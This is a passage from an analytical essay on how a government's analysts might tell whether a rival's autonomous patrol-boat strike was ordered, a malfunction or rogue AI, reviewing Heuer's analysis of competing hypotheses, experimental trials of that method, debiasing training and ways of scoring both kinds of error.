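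B's ministers would be biased if they made the gap between the ally and A too wide. If they put the chance that an attack was unordered at 99% for the ally and 33% for A, they would be excusing the ally too readily and blaming A too readily. Their average would still be 66%, the same as the average of the correct answers, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that they had no bias.

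Familiarity with rogue AI could widen this gap. Ministers who might once have asked an ally hard questions after a strike can now attribute it to rogue AI. When A offers the same explanation, they may remember the state-sponsored hackers instead. To test this, researchers would need to give officials identical incidents involving a friend and a rival, and compare the answers of those who had just read about the Hugging Face attack with those who had not.

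## Tests of training and analytic methods

Researchers have tested two ways of helping intelligence analysts judge foreign governments better. One is a procedure that makes analysts compare several explanations before choosing one. The other is training that teaches people to notice and correct their own biases. Either might help State B's analysts consider both that an attack was ordered and that it was an accident, but no trial seems to have asked people whether a government ordered an attack.

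### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known procedure is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer designed for particularly difficult intelligence problems. He thought that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, and they don't notice that the same evidence would support other answers too. His procedure has eight steps:

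1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions about the other government and things that should have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each explanation.
4. Remove any evidence that does not help to tell the explanations apart, and reconsider the list of explanations.
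5. Look down each column and try to reject explanations. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, not just the favourite.
8. Say in advance which future events would change the conclusion.

For the strike on B's coastguard ship, a short version of the table might look like this:

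| Evidence | Ordered | Malfunction | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's president threatened B two days earlier | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A's navy jammed radio signals that morning | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The boat could fire without an operator's approval | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A's foreign ministry blames the software | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A gained nothing from the strike | Against | Fits | Fits |

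The threat is consistent with a malfunction because software can also fail during a tense week. The jamming was routine, and the ministry might blame the software whatever had happened. Heuer compared such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. A minister who had counted the threat and the jamming as two signs of a plan could see from the table that neither rules out other explanations.

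However, the mark "fits" doesn't show that the threat is probably somewhat more likely before an ordered attack than before a malfunction. The table also has no row for how often A's leaders order attacks. An analyst who rejected the explanation with the most evidence against it would conclude that A's leaders hadn't ordered the attack. Yet by Bayes' rule, if A had 100 boats, an order and a malfunction were equally likely given the pointless target and the denial.

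The analyst could add a row for the base rate, but that row would count as only one mark against a malfunction, however rare malfunctions were. Heuer partly foresaw this problem. He allowed analysts to replace the marks with probabilities, and he told them to make the decision themselves rather than read it off the table. An analyst who uses probabilities and includes the base rate is close to using Bayes' rule.

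Heuer also warned against dropping an explanation just because nobody has found evidence for it. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that a test was coming soon. Heuer pointed out that if India was hiding its preparations, analysts should not have expected to see them. A's engineers might likewise hide a loss of control, and A's president might hide an order, so a lack of evidence for either does not rule it out.

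### Trials of the method

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter that sets out these steps, Heuer called the method "surprisingly effective" and "proven". Most later trials found little or no benefit.

The experiment closest to the patrol boat case was about an explosion that killed 47 sailors on the American battleship *Iowa* in 1989. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked 24 employees of a research company to weigh three possible explanations: a crewman rammed the gunpowder in too hard, static electricity set it off, or the gun captain planted a device to kill himself and others. Half of the participants used Heuer's table.

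Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches. The early batches favoured the ramming and the planted device, but the researchers judged that by the end static electricity had the least evidence against it. On average, both groups still thought the ramming was most likely. Those using the table gave static electricity a 32% chance, and the others gave it 29%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their views had changed.

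The table did help participants who had never worked as intelligence analysts. Those who used it were much less inclined to give extra weight to evidence for what they already believed. It made no significant difference for experienced analysts. Each group had only five to seven people, and nobody could tell which participants were right, because investigators never settled the cause. The trial also did not test for centralization bias, since none of the three explanations involved an order from the navy's leaders.

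Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a trial in which 50 British intelligence analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a man belonged to. They had 12 facts about him, figures for how common each trait was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. The problem did have a best answer, since by Bayes' rule the most likely tribe had a 46% chance and the next 31%. Half of the analysts had just learned Heuer's method and were told to use it.

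| | Used the method | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the answer depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The method made analysts more likely to question their assumptions but less likely to use the base rates. If B's analysts also overlooked the fact that A's leaders order most strikes, they would be more likely to make the reverse error of blaming a malfunctioning or rogue AI for a strike that A's leaders ordered. The study had so few participants, though, that the true effect on accuracy could have been a gain or a loss of more than 20 percentage points.

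The analysts also did not follow the method closely. The training required them to count only the evidence against each tribe, but just five of the 25 did so. Most also counted the evidence in favour, which Dhami and colleagues consider an advantage because it wastes less information. The trial therefore measured the effect of teaching the method in half a day, which is how B's analysts might learn it, rather than the effect of applying it perfectly.

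Real intelligence is vaguer than this, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave people reports from sources of varying reliability. Their 227 participants, all Canadians with university degrees, judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang or of an artist with no gang connection. This is a little like B's problem, because a suspicious person might see an organization behind one person's act. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether people's judgements were consistent with each other and with their own views of the evidence. People who used Heuer's method were no more consistent than the others. Both groups changed their minds less than their own estimates of the evidence implied.

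Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which users of the method tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. The tendency became stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. B's analysts might likewise list five reports from the same leak in separate rows.

The layout of the table may matter too. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found that people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the explanations were in rows and the evidence in columns. Heuer's layout, which is the other way round, gave no such benefit. In a second study, most of the Dutch military analysts did not show this bias, so the method may address a problem that many analysts don't have.

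In a 1999 study by Folker, cited by Cheikes and colleagues, the method did help intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem, though not to another. Writing the table down could also help B's ministers see where they disagree. If the defence minister marks the threat as evidence against a malfunction and the foreign minister does not, they can argue about that row. Heuer thought this was one of the method's main uses, but these trials did not test it because the participants worked alone.

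### A game and a video

Training has produced larger effects. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a computer game and a video on people in Pittsburgh. The research was part of a programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, which had chosen biases it thought affected all types of intelligence analysis. One was the fundamental attribution error, which observers of the quiz game had made. The experiment also covered the search for confirming evidence and the belief that one is less biased than others.

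In the game, which took about an hour, players searched for a missing neighbour and judged the people they met. After each level they learned how biased their judgements had been and practised avoiding the errors. The video took 30 minutes and explained the same biases with acted examples. Of the 243 people who completed the first session, 196 also took a test eight weeks later. Both kinds of training reduced the fundamental attribution error, by these standardized differences (d):

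| | Reduction right after training | Reduction eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.12 | 0.72 |
| Video | 0.38 | 0.52 |

Averaged over the three biases, bias scores were 46% lower immediately after the game and 35% lower eight weeks later. After the video, they were 19% lower immediately and 20% lower eight weeks later.

There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. It suggests that practice with feedback helps, but B's analysts would find it hard to get feedback on real attacks.

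It is also unclear whether this training would reduce centralization bias. An order from above is itself a circumstance, and readers in the essay experiment underrated such orders. Analysts who learned to look harder for circumstances might therefore suspect more often that A's president gave the order, which would worsen the bias if a fleet commander had acted alone.

### Counting both kinds of error

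Spellman compares correcting reasoning errors to repairing leaks, because fixing one may cause others. Morewedge and colleagues could not have detected this for the attribution error, because their scale counted only biased answers and not mistakes in the opposite direction. A person who learned to blame circumstances every time could have got a perfect score.

A later field experiment with game-based training had a similar limitation. It tested people with a business case about a racing team, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*. The story tempts readers to enter the race, but the data show that the car's engine will almost certainly fail, so the right decision is to withdraw. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* reports that people who had received the training were more likely to choose correctly, and treats this as evidence that the training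 does not make people overcorrect. But training that only made people more cautious would also have led more of them to withdraw. A second case, in which racing was the right choice, would have shown whether the training had improved their judgment or only made them more cautious.

The same test would work for attacks. Suppose analysts judge 100 attacks by A's boats, of which A's leaders ordered 60. The invented figures below show how many they get right before training and after two different courses:

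| | Ordered attacks judged correctly | Unordered attacks judged correctly | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 70 |
| After course 1 | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 70 |
| After course 2 | 54 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 82 |

Both courses halve the number of times that analysts blame A's leaders for an attack they did not order, from 24 to 12. But analysts who took course 1 also mistake 18 ordered attacks for accidents, up from six. They are more willing to believe in accidents but no better at recognizing them. A researcher who counted only the attacks wrongly blamed on A's leaders would miss this and think the courses equally good.

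Researchers should also ask analysts for probabilities, since a cabinet needs to know whether "probably ordered" means 55% or 95%. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the leaders ordered the attack and 0 if they did not, so lower scores are better. If the evidence supports a 60% chance of an order, an analyst who says 60% will average 0.24, and one who says 90% will average 0.33. Analysts therefore do best by stating the probability they believe. Researchers should report the scores for ordered and unordered attacks separately, because an average over both can hide a shift from one error to the other.

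If malfunctions cause half of the attacks in a training course but only one in ten real attacks, analysts may learn to expect malfunctions too often. In the luggage experiments, people raised more false alarms when targets were common. An instructor could reduce this risk by using a realistic mix of cases, or by varying the base rate between sets of cases and telling analysts what it is for each set.

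None of these trials had people judge how united a foreign government was, and none followed analysts through a real crisis. Historical cases with known answers would be a partial substitute, but there are few, and analysts would recognize the U-2 over Cuba even if researchers changed the names. Invented attacks with stated odds would be easier to score.

There also appears to be no published trial of whether AI models help analysts tell ordered attacks from unordered ones. A model could fill in Heuer's table and suggest explanations that an analyst had missed. It could also copy a mistake from the official record into every row. This might have happened if a model in Payne's games had filled in such a table from a log that listed accidents as choices. A fair trial would compare analysts working alone with analysts using a model, and would include attacks that the model wrongly calls ordered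 and others that it wrongly calls accidents. This would show whether analysts catch both kinds of mistake or only the kind they expect.
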